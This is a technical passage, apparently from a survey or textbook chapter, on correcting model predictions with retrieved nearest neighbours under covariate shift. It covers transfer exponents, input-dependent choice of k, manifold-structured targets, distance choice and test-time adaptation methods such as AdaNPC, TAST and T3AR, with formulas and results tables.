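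Wakayama tested the rule on 2,000 small tasks with DistilGPT2, a compact language model. Each task had ten labelled examples of a hidden function, such as "add 3 and keep the last digit", and one new digit to apply it to. In the noisy tasks, each label had a 55% chance of being replaced by a random digit.

| Number of steps | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0747 |
| Always 8 | 0.0734 |
| Chosen for each task (11.2 on average) | 0.0719 |

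The rule tended to choose fewer steps for the noisy tasks, as it should. The improvements over no update are small, about 2% for the fixed number of steps and 4% for the rule, but both are statistically clear, as is the rule's advantage over the fixed number.

The paper studies labelled examples in the model's prompt that come from the same task as the question, so applying its results to retrieved neighbours is an inference. The formula for $g_T$ applies to examples from any source, since it depends only on gradients. The ideal amount of training may not carry over, because it depends on the assumption that examples with similar gradients have similar true residuals, which may be false for neighbours retrieved by some other distance.

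Wakayama's rule also needs held-out residuals. Memorised examples would make the noise ratio look high, and the rule would stop too early.

The linear approximation is reliable only for small updates. Wakayama's bound on the difference between the real and linearised corrections grows with the square of $\rho T$, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound. The result for unlimited training therefore describes the linear model and may not hold for a real network. The analysis also uses squared loss. For the log loss used for language models, only the first step has an equally simple formula.

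Fine-tuning on retrieved text usually ties the number of steps to the number of neighbours, because current methods take one gradient step on each retrieved sequence (*Efficient Test-Time Finetuning of LLMs via Convex Reconstruction and Gradient Caching*, 2026). If a system does better with 50 neighbours than with 20, the reason could be the extra examples or the extra training. SIFT's stopping rule sets the number of steps separately, but it doesn't use the model's residuals.

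Changing the order of training tests the linear approximation. When a system trains on similar neighbours one at a time with plain gradient descent, each step partly overwrites the earlier ones, so the last neighbour has the most influence. Training on the nearest neighbour last should therefore work slightly better. Hardt and Sun found that it worked significantly worse. They used Adam instead of plain gradient descent, and their updates may have been too large for the linear approximation to hold. Either way, the step counts that the theory recommends are a starting point for language models, and users still need to check them on held-out examples.

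## How covariate shift thins out the neighbours

The corrections described so far work best when stored points lie close to the test input, but under covariate shift they often don't. A network is more likely to be wrong on inputs that were rare in training, and these inputs also have few stored points nearby to correct it with. This problem did not arise in the running example because the training inputs covered $[0,1]$ evenly, so 0.95 had as many close neighbours as 0.5.

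### How far away the neighbours are

A small ball of radius $r$ around $x$ contains a share of about $p_S(x)\,V_d\,r^d$ of the source inputs, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Among $n$ stored source points, about $n\,p_S(x)\,V_d\,r^d$ fall inside the ball. Setting this number equal to $k$ gives the approximate distance to the $k$-th neighbour:

$$r_k(x)\approx\left(\frac{k}{V_d\,n\,p_S(x)}\right)^{1/d}.$$

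The distance grows as the training density falls, and the dimension determines how quickly. For 10,000 stored points, the table gives the width of a cube around the test input that contains ten of them on average. The first width is for a density of 1, which is the density everywhere if the inputs fill a cube of width 1 evenly. The second is for a density 100 times lower.

| Dimensions | Density 1 | Density 0.01 | Ratio |
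|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.6 |

In ten dimensions, the thinner data hardly changes the width of the cube that holds the ten nearest points, but only because those points were already far away. Even at full density, the cube is half as wide as the whole dataset.

### The transfer exponent

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure the thinning with a single number, the transfer exponent $\gamma$. Write $P_S(B(x,r))$ and $P_T(B(x,r))$ for the shares of source and target inputs within a distance $r$ of $x$, and $\Delta$ for the greatest distance between any two inputs. The transfer exponent is the smallest $\gamma\ge 0$ for which some constant $C>0$ satisfies

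$$P_S(B(x,r))\;\ge\;C\left(\frac{r}{\Delta}\right)^{\gamma}P_T(B(x,r))$$

at practically every target input $x$ and for every radius $r$ up to $\Delta$. In words, the source must put some fraction of the target's share into every ball around a target input. That fraction may shrink as the balls get smaller, but no faster than $r^\gamma$.

- If the density ratio $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ never exceeds some limit, $\gamma=0$. In the running example the ratio is at most 10.
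- If the target is uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the source density falls to zero at the centre like $|x|^a$, then $\gamma=a$.
- If the source fills a square and the target lies on a line through it, $\gamma=1$, the difference in dimension.
- If some target inputs lie outside the region that the source covers, $\gamma=\infty$.

The exponent depends on the direction of the shift. Training data from the whole square can help with a target on the line, but in the reverse case the training data helps little.

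Kpotufe and Martinet used $\gamma$ to find how fast a two-class classifier can learn from $n_S$ labelled source points and $n_T$ labelled target points. Suppose that the probability of each class is a Lipschitz function, which means that it changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, and that the target inputs cover a $d$-dimensional region fairly evenly. Then the classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by an amount of the order of

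$$\Bigl(n_S^{\,(d+2)/(d+2+\gamma)}+n_T\Bigr)^{-(\beta+1)/(d+2)} .$$

The constant $\beta\ge 0$ is larger if fewer test inputs have nearly even odds. A plain vote among the $k$ nearest points of the pooled sample achieves this rate with a suitable $k$. In the worst case, no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, even when given both input distributions exactly. Collecting more unlabelled target inputs therefore doesn't improve the rate.

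The first term in the brackets converts source labels into an equivalent number of target labels. With a million source labels, two dimensions and no constants, the conversion gives:

| Transfer exponent | Equivalent number of target labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 |

A few thousand labelled target points would add almost nothing to the million source points at $\gamma=0$, but would contribute more than the source does at $\gamma=4$. With source data alone, the rate is $n_S^{-(\beta+1)/(d+2+\gamma)}$, so the shift slows learning as much as $\gamma$ extra dimensions would.

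Nobody knows $\gamma$ in practice, but Kpotufe and Martinet also give a procedure that doesn't need $\gamma$ to choose which target inputs to label. It pools the source points with unlabelled target points. It then selects a target point for labelling only if fewer than $k$ of its $2k$ nearest neighbours in the pool are labelled or already selected, and it repeats this check for several values of $k$. If there is enough source data near the target, the procedure most likely selects no points. Someone extending a datastore could use the same check to decide where new labels would be most useful.

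The transfer exponent has two weaknesses as a guide to local correction. It ignores constant factors, so a region where training points are 100 times scarcer still has $\gamma=0$. It also depends on the worst target input, however unusual that input is. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, describe a later refinement that averages over target inputs instead:

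$$\mathbb E_{X\sim p_T}\left[\frac{1}{P_S(B(X,r))}\right].$$

Multiplying this by $\sigma^2/n$ gives roughly the average noise in a prediction that averages all the labels within distance $r$. They point out that local averages can still work under fairly severe shifts, which only slow the rate at which useful labels accumulate near a test input.

Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly's results concern ensembles of randomly partitioned models, which are similar to random forests. Each model averages the labels in the cell that contains the test input. A single cell can be too small to hold enough source points, but many overlapping cells together cover a wider area. They proved that one such ensemble reaches the best possible rate on a class of severe shifts if it has enough members. Their analysis suggests that worse shifts require larger ensembles.

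### Choosing k separately at each input

A fixed $k$ treats dense and sparse regions alike. Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024), in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, let $k$ depend on the test input when predicting a numerical label. Suppose that the mean label $\mu$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The average of the neighbours' labels then misses $\mu(x)$ by at most $L\,r_k(x)$, apart from noise. Without the constant $V_d$, the expected squared error is at most

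$$\underbrace{L^2\left(\frac{k}{n\,p_S(x)}\right)^{2/d}}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{k}}_{\text{variance}} .$$

More neighbours reduce the variance but come from farther away, the same trade-off as in the bound by Basu and colleagues. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

$$k^*(x)=\left(\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{2L^2}\right)^{d/(d+2)}\bigl(n\,p_S(x)\bigr)^{2/(d+2)},$$

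and the squared error at this $k$ is proportional to $(n\,p_S(x))^{-2/(d+2)}$. The theorems include additional factors of $\log n$, because their guarantees hold at all test inputs simultaneously.

For a Lipschitz function in two dimensions, both exponents have size one half, so where the training density is 100 times lower, the best $k$ is 10 times smaller and the squared error is 10 times larger. In ten dimensions the exponents have size one sixth, so both change by a factor of only 2.2. The table shows the actual values for 10,000 stored points, with $L=\sigma=1$.

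| Dimensions | Density | Best k | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 18 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.73 |

In ten dimensions, the error in the dense region is larger than the error in the sparse region in two dimensions, even though ten dimensions would seem safer from the ratio alone. Reducing that dense-region error to 0.02 would take more than 200 billion stored points.

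The neighbours' absolute error matters because it determines whether their average is more accurate than the network. If the network's squared error in the sparse region is 0.3, the neighbours' average is more accurate there in two dimensions but less accurate in ten, even though the ratio between its errors in the two regions is small in ten dimensions. If the network's squared error in two dimensions rises from 0.01 in the dense region to 0.5 in the sparse one, the neighbours' average is less accurate than the network in the dense region but more accurate in the sparse one, even though its own error grows tenfold. Covariate shift favours the neighbours only if it raises the network's error more than theirs.

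Using the wrong $k$ also increases the error. In two dimensions, keeping $k=100$ in the sparse region raises the squared error from 0.20 to 1.01, because the hundredth neighbour is too far away. Using $k=10$ everywhere raises the error in the dense region from 0.02 to 0.10, because ten labels leave too much noise.

The formula for $k^*$ requires the density $p_S(x)$, which Zamolodtchikov and Hang estimate from the distance $R_\ell(x)$ to the $\ell$-th neighbour:

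$$\hat p(x)=\frac{\ell}{n\,R_\ell(x)^d},\qquad \ell\approx\log n .$$

For 10,000 points, $\ell$ is about 9. If the ninth neighbour in two dimensions is at a distance of 0.03, the estimated density is 1 and the formula gives $k=100$. If the distance is 0.3, the estimated density is 0.01 and $k=10$. An estimate from nine points is crude, but it only has to be right to within a constant factor. The method also keeps $k$ between $\log n$ and $n$.

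### How much a variable k gains

To average the error over the target, Zamolodtchikov and Hang look at how much of the target lies where the source is sparse. Let $\theta$ be the largest exponent for which $\mathbb E_{X\sim p_T}[p_S(X)^{-\theta}]$ stays finite, or the limit of such exponents. A large $\theta$ means that few target inputs fall in sparse regions, so large values are good here, unlike those of the transfer exponent. For a Lipschitz function, and leaving out logarithms, they guarantee squared errors of the order of

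$$n^{-\min\left(\theta,\;2/(d+2)\right)}\ \text{with variable }k,\qquad n^{-\min\left(\theta/(\theta+1),\;2/(d+2)\right)}\ \text{with fixed }k .$$

In two dimensions with $\theta=\tfrac12$, the two guarantees are $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1/3}$. With a million points, that is 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. A fixed $k$ might do better than its guarantee on a particular problem.

Exponential distributions illustrate how much shift the variable $k$ can handle. If source and target inputs are both exponential, $\theta$ is the source mean divided by the target mean. In one dimension, the variable $k$ achieves the best rate, $n^{-2/3}$, as long as the target mean is less than 1.5 times the source mean. Whenever the target mean exceeds the source mean, the target has a heavier tail, so the density ratio is unbounded and the transfer exponent is infinite. A theory based on the transfer exponent would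 therefore predict that source data is nearly useless, even in cases where the variable $k$ achieves the best rate.

Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, proved matching lower bounds, so in the worst case no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. The paper also covers datastores that mix $n$ source points with $m$ target points. The method chooses one $k$ for each sample, and its squared error at $x$ is of the order of

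$$\bigl(n\,p_S(x)+m\,p_T(x)\bigr)^{-2/(d+2)} .$$

Whichever sample is denser near $x$ dominates the prediction there, so using both samples can work better than using either alone. Suppose the inputs are exponential, the target mean is three times the source mean, and there are a million source points and a thousand target points. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the squared error is 0.01 with either sample alone and 0.003 with both. The source points supply neighbours for small inputs, and the target points supply them for the large inputs that the source rarely produces. A thousand labelled target points can therefore help even with a million source points, which agrees with the translation experiments.

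Both papers assume that the share of points in any ball of radius up to 1 is proportional, within constant factors, to the density at its centre. Uniform, exponential and Pareto distributions satisfy this, but Gaussian distributions and densities that fall to zero at a point do not. The formula for $k$ also requires the dimension and the smoothness of $\mu$, which a user would have to estimate or tune.

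### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Neural network representations often have hundreds of dimensions, but real data rarely fills them all, so the neighbours can thin out less than the number of dimensions suggests. If the stored points lie on a two-dimensional surface inside a ten-dimensional space, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^2$, and the formulas above apply with $d=2$.

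Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, studied a harder case, in which only the target has this structure. The source fills all $D$ dimensions, and the target inputs lie within a distance $\rho$ of a smooth $d$-dimensional surface. A collection of images of all kinds might be the source, for example, and one person's handwritten digits the target. For a Lipschitz function, the effective number of labels is

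$$n_{\text{eff}}=n_S^{(d+2)/(D+2)}+n_T .$$

If $\rho$ is well below $n_{\text{eff}}^{-1/(d+2)}$, the best possible squared error is of the order of $n_{\text{eff}}^{-2/(d+2)}$, the same as if the target lay exactly on the surface. If $\rho$ is well above that threshold, the error is of the order of

$$\bigl(n_S+n_T\,\rho^{\,d-D}\bigr)^{-2/(D+2)} .$$

Suppose the target points lie on a two-dimensional surface in a ten-dimensional space, and there are a million source labels and 10,000 target labels. The source labels are worth only about 100 target labels, because the source points are spread around the surface in all ten dimensions and few lie close to it. The threshold for $\rho$ is about 0.1, and below it the squared error is about 0.01, again ignoring constants. The error rises to 0.04 at $\rho=0.3$ and to 0.1 at $\rho=1$, which is about what the source data would give alone.

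When the target has simple structure, most of the benefit comes from labelled points that share that structure. A general-purpose datastore still does not behave as if it were low-dimensional.

Wang, Deb and Mukherjee used local polynomial regression, which fits a small polynomial to nearby points, instead of averaging the neighbours' labels. For smoother functions this gives faster rates than averaging can. They also use a simple check of the dimension near a point, which compares the distances to its $k$-th and $(k/2)$-th neighbours:

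$$\hat d=\frac{\log 2}{\log\bigl(r_k/r_{k/2}\bigr)} .$$

The data is locally two-dimensional if the 20th neighbour is 1.41 times as far away as the 10th, and about ten-dimensional if it is 1.07 times as far away. The same calculation on a network's representations would roughly show which rows of the tables above apply.

### When only the average matters

Sometimes the goal is an average over the target, such as a frozen model's mean loss on the new inputs, and not a good prediction at each one. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, estimates such averages by giving each of $m$ unlabelled target inputs the average value at its $k$ nearest labelled source points. Under Viel's conditions, the mean squared error for a Lipschitz function is at most a constant times

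$$\frac1m+\frac1n+\left(\frac kn\right)^{\min(1,\,2/d)} .$$

A single neighbour can be the best choice for estimating a model's average loss. Averaging over the whole target cancels most of the noise in individual labels, so there is little reason to accept the bias of more distant neighbours. A $k$ tuned for this purpose could therefore be far too small for correcting the model's individual predictions.

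The inputs may be unbounded, and the target may have a heavier tail than the source, "as long as it is not twice as heavy". For Gaussian inputs in one dimension, the target's variance must be less than twice the source's. Viel also proved that if the main condition on the densities holds only in a weaker form, which allows a worse mismatch in the tails, no method can guarantee an error that falls like $1/n$, however many bounded derivatives the function has.

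Unbounded inputs generally also require a cutoff. If the neighbours are farther away than a fixed radius, the method sets the estimate to zero, since distant labels provide no information about a general smooth function at $x$. Zero is an arbitrary guess when the method estimates labels, but when it estimates residuals, zero leaves the network's output unchanged.

### Test inputs outside the training data

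Every test input has $k$ nearest neighbours, even if it is unlike anything in the datastore. More source data brings the neighbours closer when the input lies inside the region that the source covers, but an input outside that region can't have a neighbour closer than the region's edge. Zamolodtchikov and Hang note that if source and target do not overlap, the error stays above a constant however much source data there is.

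In the running example, take the test input 1.1 and an unlimited supply of stored points on $[0,1]$. The nearest neighbours all lie at the edge, where the label is 1 and the residual is $1/6$. Copying the label leaves an error of 0.21, because the true value is 1.21. Adding the residual to the network's output of 0.933 gives 1.10 and leaves an error of 0.11. Both improve on the uncorrected error of 0.277. But we can't tell from points on $[0,1]$, however many there are, whether the function continues smoothly past the edge.

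Partial overlap limits the damage. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of target inputs lies where the transfer condition fails. Kpotufe and Martinet showed that this adds at most

$$\min\Bigl(\varepsilon,\;C\,(1+n_T)^{-(\beta+1)/(d+2)}\Bigr)$$

to the bound on the excess error rate. If 5% of the target inputs lie outside, they add at most five percentage points, which no amount of source data will remove. Labelled target points can, and the second term in the formula is the rate at which they do so. The startup whose healthy blood samples all came from students was in this position.

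### From predicting labels to correcting a network

These theorems all concern predictions made from the neighbours alone, with no frozen network. They also assume a fixed way of measuring distance between inputs, whereas retrieval systems often measure it with a representation that a network learned from the same data. The rates describe worst cases and omit constants that may matter more than the exponents at realistic sample sizes.

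The argument carries over to residual correction if the residuals come from held-out points. Suppose that the true residual changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance. The same steps then bound the squared error of the corrected prediction by

$$L_r^2\left(\frac{k}{n\,p_S(x)}\right)^{2/d}+\frac{\sigma^2}{k} .$$

Only the bias term changes. The best $k$ is larger by a factor of $(L/L_r)^{2d/(d+2)}$, and the squared error is smaller by the same factor. This is an inference from the formula for label averages, not a theorem in any of these papers, though guided regression is based on the same idea.

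If the residual varies a tenth as fast as the labels, then in two dimensions the best $k$ in the sparse region rises from 10 to 100 and the squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.02. That equals the error of label averaging in the dense region, so the network has made up for a hundredfold shortage of neighbours. In ten dimensions, the error in the dense region falls from 0.34 to 0.007, but the best $k$ rises to about 820, and those neighbours come from a cube almost 0.8 wide. In the sparse region, the formula gives a neighbourhood wider than the entire dataset, so the correction is hardly local and the formula's assumption of constant density no longer makes sense.

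The exponents of $n$ and $p_S(x)$ are the same as before, so a smoother residual delays the effect of scarce neighbours but does not remove it. The residual also may not be smoother than the labels. If the network's output changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of distance, we know only that $L_r\le L+L_f$, so the residual can vary faster than the labels, as in the earlier ripple example.

In sparse regions, few training points constrained the network, so its errors may change quickly from one input to the next. A flexible model also tends to fit isolated training points more closely than crowded ones, because no nearby labels constrain the fit. Memorisation may therefore shrink training residuals most where the network most needs correcting, which makes held-out labels from those regions especially valuable.

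## Choosing the distance, and results on shifted data

The theorems on scarce neighbours all take the distance between inputs as given, but in practice someone has to choose it, and different choices give different neighbours. In raw pixels, a photograph of a white dog on snow may be closest to one of a white cat on snow, because the background fills most of the picture. In the features of a network trained to recognise animals, the photograph would be near those of other dogs, but the features might not capture the dog's age, which the task never required. A separate embedding model, like the one SIFT uses to search for text, keeps the distinctions that its own training rewarded.

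The best distance also depends on the correction. Label blending needs neighbours with the same label as the test input, while residual correction needs neighbours on which the network makes the same error. That is why RACE includes the model's forecast in its search.

Zancato, Achille and colleagues measured how much the choice can matter in *Train/Test-Time Adaptation with Retrieval*. Their method, T3AR, retrieves unlabelled images from a pool of about two million to help train a classifier. In one experiment, they gave the classifier a fifth of the usual labelled data and varied only how T3AR chose images from the pool. DINO is a network trained to produce similar representations for an image and altered copies of it, and CLIP is trained to match images with captions. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

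| Task | Random images | Nearest by DINO | Nearest by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 61.4 | 62.4 | 66.0 |
| Aircraft models | 18.4 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| Bird species | 48.2 | 54.0 | 55.5 |
| Indoor scenes | 62.2 | 66.6 | 67.6 |
| Dog breeds | 83.9 | 86.9 | 87.3 |

CLIP did best on every task, but T3AR never uses labels for the retrieved images, so the table doesn't show how often the neighbours would have had the right label.

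### When retrieval matches the style

A shift such as blur or a new camera can move the representations of all test inputs. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, one that separates cats from dogs and one that measures blur. The datastore contains a sharp cat at $(0,0)$ and a blurred dog at $(1,2)$. A sharp photograph of another cat lands at $(0.2,0)$, where its squared distance is 0.04 to the cat and 4.64 to the dog. If the camera is out of focus, the photograph lands at $(0.2,2)$ instead. The squared distances are then 4.04 and 0.64, so retrieval returns the dog.

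In general, let $\phi(x)$ be the representation of a test input without the shift, $\phi_i$ a stored representation and $v$ the vector that the shift adds. The squared distance becomes

$$\lVert\phi(x)+v-\phi_i\rVert^2=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_i\rVert^2+2\,v\cdot(\phi(x)-\phi_i)+\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every stored point, so it doesn't affect which ones are nearest. The middle term makes stored points further in the direction of $v$ relatively closer. Here, those are pictures that are already blurred. If every stored picture were equally sharp, the blur would lengthen all the distances without changing their order.

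The labelling rule for photographs has not changed, but the covariate-shift condition now fails for the representation, because the area around $(0.2,2)$ used to contain dogs and now also contains cats.

One remedy is to move the representations back. NEO does this by subtracting the mean representation of the test inputs, which removes $v$ if the source and target would otherwise have had the same mean. If the new camera also captures more cats than the old one, the subtraction removes part of that real difference too.

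Another remedy is to train a representation that is insensitive to style. In *Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2022) add a small network on top of the frozen one and train it on labelled source images so that a picture and an altered copy of it both land near the average for their class. In the example above, shrinking the blur coordinate to less than 39% of its original scale would make the cat the nearest neighbour again. This training prepares the system only for the kinds of shift that the altered copies imitate. At test time, Choi and colleagues also pull each new representation towards the nearest class average, which makes matters worse if that average belongs to the wrong class.

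### Checks at test time

A system can compare the distance from a test input to its neighbours with the typical distance for source inputs. With 100 stored points in the running example, the tenth neighbour is about 0.05 away in the middle of the interval, 0.10 away at the edge and 0.20 away at $x=1.1$. A threshold of 0.10 would flag 1.1 as unusual. The typical distances should come from held-out source inputs, because training can group the training examples more neatly than new ones, as it did in the LAPE simulation. Distances among training examples could then make ordinary test inputs seem unusual.

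A large distance is a reason for caution, but a correction can still help. At a distance of 1.1, residual correction removes more than 40% of the line's error. A correction can also do harm when the distance is small. The blurred cat is 0.8 from the dog, four times as far as the sharp cat was from its nearest neighbour, so a distance check would probably catch the mistake. If the blurred dog had been at $(0.3,2)$ instead, the distance would have been only 0.1, and the wrong neighbour would have passed the check.

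Agreement among the neighbours gives further evidence. For residuals, we can check whether their average is large compared with its uncertainty. With ten neighbours and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, this uncertainty is $0.2/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.06$. The average residual near $x=0.95$ is typically about twice as large, while near $x=0.211$ it is usually too small to tell from noise. For classes, a split vote may mean that the input is near a class boundary, that the labels are noisy, or that the distance is a poor one. In each case it makes sense to correct less. But agreement can't rule out a match on style, because ten blurred dogs share a label just as ten cats do.

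A developer who knows the likely shift can test for this failure before deployment by blurring held-out source images and checking whether their neighbours still have the right labels.

### AdaNPC: a memory of labelled images

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaNPC*, tested retrieval on images whose style or setting differed from the training data. Their method keeps the network's representation but replaces its output layer with a vote among neighbours, which amounts to label blending with $\lambda=1$. It has four steps:

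1. Store the representation of every source training image together with its label.
2. For each test image, find the $k$ stored representations with the highest cosine similarity $w_j$, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1.
3. Add up the similarities for each class and turn the totals into probabilities:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{S_{c'}}},\qquad S_c=\sum_{j:\,y_j=c}w_j .$$

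4. If the prediction is confident enough, add the test image to the memory with its predicted label.

With this formula, confidence rises with the number of neighbours, even if the proportion in each class stays the same. Suppose that every similarity is 0.9 and that 60% of the neighbours are dogs and 40% are cats. With ten neighbours, the totals are 5.4 and 3.6, and the probability of "dog" is 0.86. With 50 neighbours, it is 0.9999. Many divided votes can therefore pass a fixed confidence threshold when $k$ is large.

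Zhang and colleagues proved a bound for two classes under covariate shift, using a plain vote. With high probability, the error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at most the order of

$$\left(\Bigl(\frac1k\Bigr)^{1/4}+\Bigl(\frac{k}{c\,n_S}\Bigr)^{1/d}\right)^{1+\beta},$$

where $n_S$ is the number of stored source images and $d$ is the dimension of the representation. The part with $1/k$ comes from noise in the labels and the other from the distance to the neighbours. The bound has three main premises:

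- The source covers at least a share $c$ of every small ball around a target input, and the source and target densities both stay between two positive limits.
- The probability of each class is a Lipschitz function.
- Few target inputs have nearly even odds, with $\beta$ as in Kpotufe and Martinet's rate.

The premise about density gives a transfer exponent of zero, so the theorem does not cover targets where the source becomes arbitrarily sparse. The theorem also assumes that the labelling rule is the same for source and target representations, an assumption that fails for the blurred cat.

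Zhang and colleagues let $k$ grow like $\log n_S$, which makes the bound fall to zero, but very slowly. Ignoring constants, the noise term is 0.52 for a million stored images and 0.44 for a trillion, so the theorem is little help in predicting accuracy at realistic sizes.

Another of their bounds covers the added test points. They argue that it is tighter because the target surrounds a test input more fully than the source does. But they don't account for the number of points, and a hundred test images may be much more thinly spread than 50,000 source images. Even so, adding points to a memory can never increase the distance to the $k$ nearest ones.

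Their labels are a bigger problem. The proof assumes that the guessed labels are right on average, so an input with a 70% chance of belonging to class 1 should be stored with that label 70% of the time. A confident majority vote would always store it as class 1. The assumption therefore holds only where the class is practically certain and the vote is correct.

### What AdaNPC achieved

The main tests used five image collections. Each contains several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and the network was tested on a domain it had not trained on. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

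| Collection | Ordinary network | AdaNPC |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.8 | 98.5 |
| Photographs from four datasets (VLCS) | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| Art, cartoons, photographs and sketches (PACS) | 86.7 | 88.8 |
| Six image styles, 345 classes (DomainNet) | 41.3 | 42.9 |
| Wild animals at new camera locations (TerraIncognita) | 53.0 | 53.9 |
| Average | 71.3 | 72.7 |

The best of the other methods in this comparison averaged 71.7%. Zhang and colleagues chose AdaNPC's settings using labelled images from the test domain, which a deployed system might not have. On the digits, choosing the settings with source images alone made little difference, and accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.6%. In one test on PACS, using 50 to 100 neighbours improved an ordinary network's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while using 150 improved it by 1.4.

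No experiment compares AdaNPC with and without the added test points while keeping everything else the same. The closest one used digit images and a network trained for nearest-neighbour prediction, which reached 98.1% accuracy without AdaNPC and 98.5% with it. If the 98.1% came from voting with the source images alone, the added points account for the gain of 0.4 percentage points, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether it did.

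The added points probably matter more when a shift happens gradually. In another experiment, a network trained on upright digits received digits turned by 15, 30, 45, 60 and then 75 degrees. At 75 degrees, AdaNPC's accuracy was more than 50% higher than that of the network without adaptation. By then the memory contained many digits turned by 60 degrees, which are much better neighbours for digits turned by 75 degrees than upright ones are. Wrong guesses stored in the memory can also spread from one angle to the next.

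AdaNPC also kept its 63.4% accuracy on source images after adapting to a series of DomainNet styles. Tent keeps changing the network's weights, and its accuracy on source images fell from 63.4% to 5.3%.

The results on blurred images are weaker. The table gives percentage error rates on ImageNet photographs with four kinds of blur, each at its strongest level. In the last column, the network replaces the averages and spreads stored in its normalisation layers with those of the test images. This needs no neighbours or labels.

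| Blur | Ordinary network | AdaNPC | New normalisation statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 82.1 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| Glass | 90.2 | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| Motion | 85.2 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| Zoom | 77.5 | 60.6 | 60.0 |

Retrieval helped with three kinds of blur and slightly hurt performance on defocus blur, but readjusting the network did better on all four. This would be expected if blur mainly moves the representations. The two approaches can also be combined, and adding AdaNPC to ETA, a stronger method that updates the normalisation layers, lowered ETA's error by a further 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points. When test images arrived one at a time, Tent and ETA had error rates above 99%, while AdaNPC's did not change.

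Some failures had causes other than blur. For one giraffe, most of the nearest neighbours were people and dogs in a similar pose. The vote had low confidence, so an agreement check would have caught the error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a person could also remove obviously wrong neighbours.

### Neighbours without labels

If blurred images have poor neighbours among sharp ones, we can instead look for neighbours among other blurred images. Jang, Chung and Chung (2022) do this in *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* with a method called TAST, which needs no source data at test time. TAST stores the representations of earlier test images, grouped by predicted class, and drops those with the least confident predictions. For each new image, it finds the nearest stored images and takes a vote among their predicted classes. It then trains several small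 modules on top of the frozen network for a few steps to match this vote, and averages their predictions.

TAST assumes that neighbouring test images usually share a class and that the predictions for most of them are right. These neighbours have the same style as the test image but no true labels. TAST can therefore correct scattered mistakes, but not a mistake that the network makes throughout a region.

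On four image datasets, TAST raised a small network's average accuracy from 64.2% to 66.4%. T3A, an earlier method that also stores test images but does not use a vote among neighbours, reached 65.4%. Tent lowered accuracy to 62.8%.

T3AR searches a pool of unlabelled images, separate from the source and test data, for images similar to the test images. It trains the network to represent these images differently from the test images. It also trains the network on its own predictions for the test images, averaged over altered copies. These updates apply to the whole target at once, so T3AR is not a local correction. It assumes that the pool contains images similar enough to be informative, and that most of these belong to a different class from the test image.

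Zancato and colleagues compared T3AR with AdaContrast, a similar method that does not use retrieval, using different shares of the unlabelled target images. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Method | DomainNet-126, 1% | DomainNet-126, 100% | VisDA-C, 1% | VisDA-C, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.6 | 55.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AdaContrast | 60.6 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| T3AR | 63.5 | 67.5 | 70.2 | 85.9 |

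Retrieved images helped when there were few target images and hurt slightly when there were many. The benefit also depended on which images were in the pool. With a tenth of the target images, T3AR averaged 71.9% over the two datasets, compared with 69.3% for AdaContrast, which used no pool. When Zancato and colleagues removed the standard ImageNet images from the pool, T3AR's average fell to 62.2%.

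Later work has avoided guessed labels or studied the limits of adapting without labels. LAPE, tested on corrupted images in 2026, uses labelled examples from the target. Also in 2026, Zhou and colleagues developed a theory of how quickly a model recovers after a shift when it sees only unlabelled inputs. They argue that AdaNPC's assumptions limit how far its guarantees apply in practice. They also show that related test inputs, such as consecutive video frames, carry less information than independent ones. In their model, a batch of $B$ inputs is worth only

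$$\frac{B}{C},\qquad C=1+\frac{4\sqrt{\varrho}}{1-\sqrt{\varrho}},$$

independent ones, where $\varrho$, between 0 and 1, is larger if the dependence between inputs fades more slowly. At $\varrho=0.25$, 50 frames count as ten. The formula concerns gradient updates, but a memory full of nearly identical frames has a similar weakness, because their guessed labels are likely to be wrong together.

### Tables split by time

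Many practical datasets are tables, with a row for each case, such as a loan, and a column for each property. Two recent models for such data have retrieval built in. According to *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025), TabR finds neighbours in a learned representation and combines information from their representations and labels, giving more weight to closer ones. ModernNCA learns a representation for nearest-neighbour prediction and averages the neighbours' labels. Neither corrects a frozen predictor, but both depend on old labelled rows being useful for new ones.

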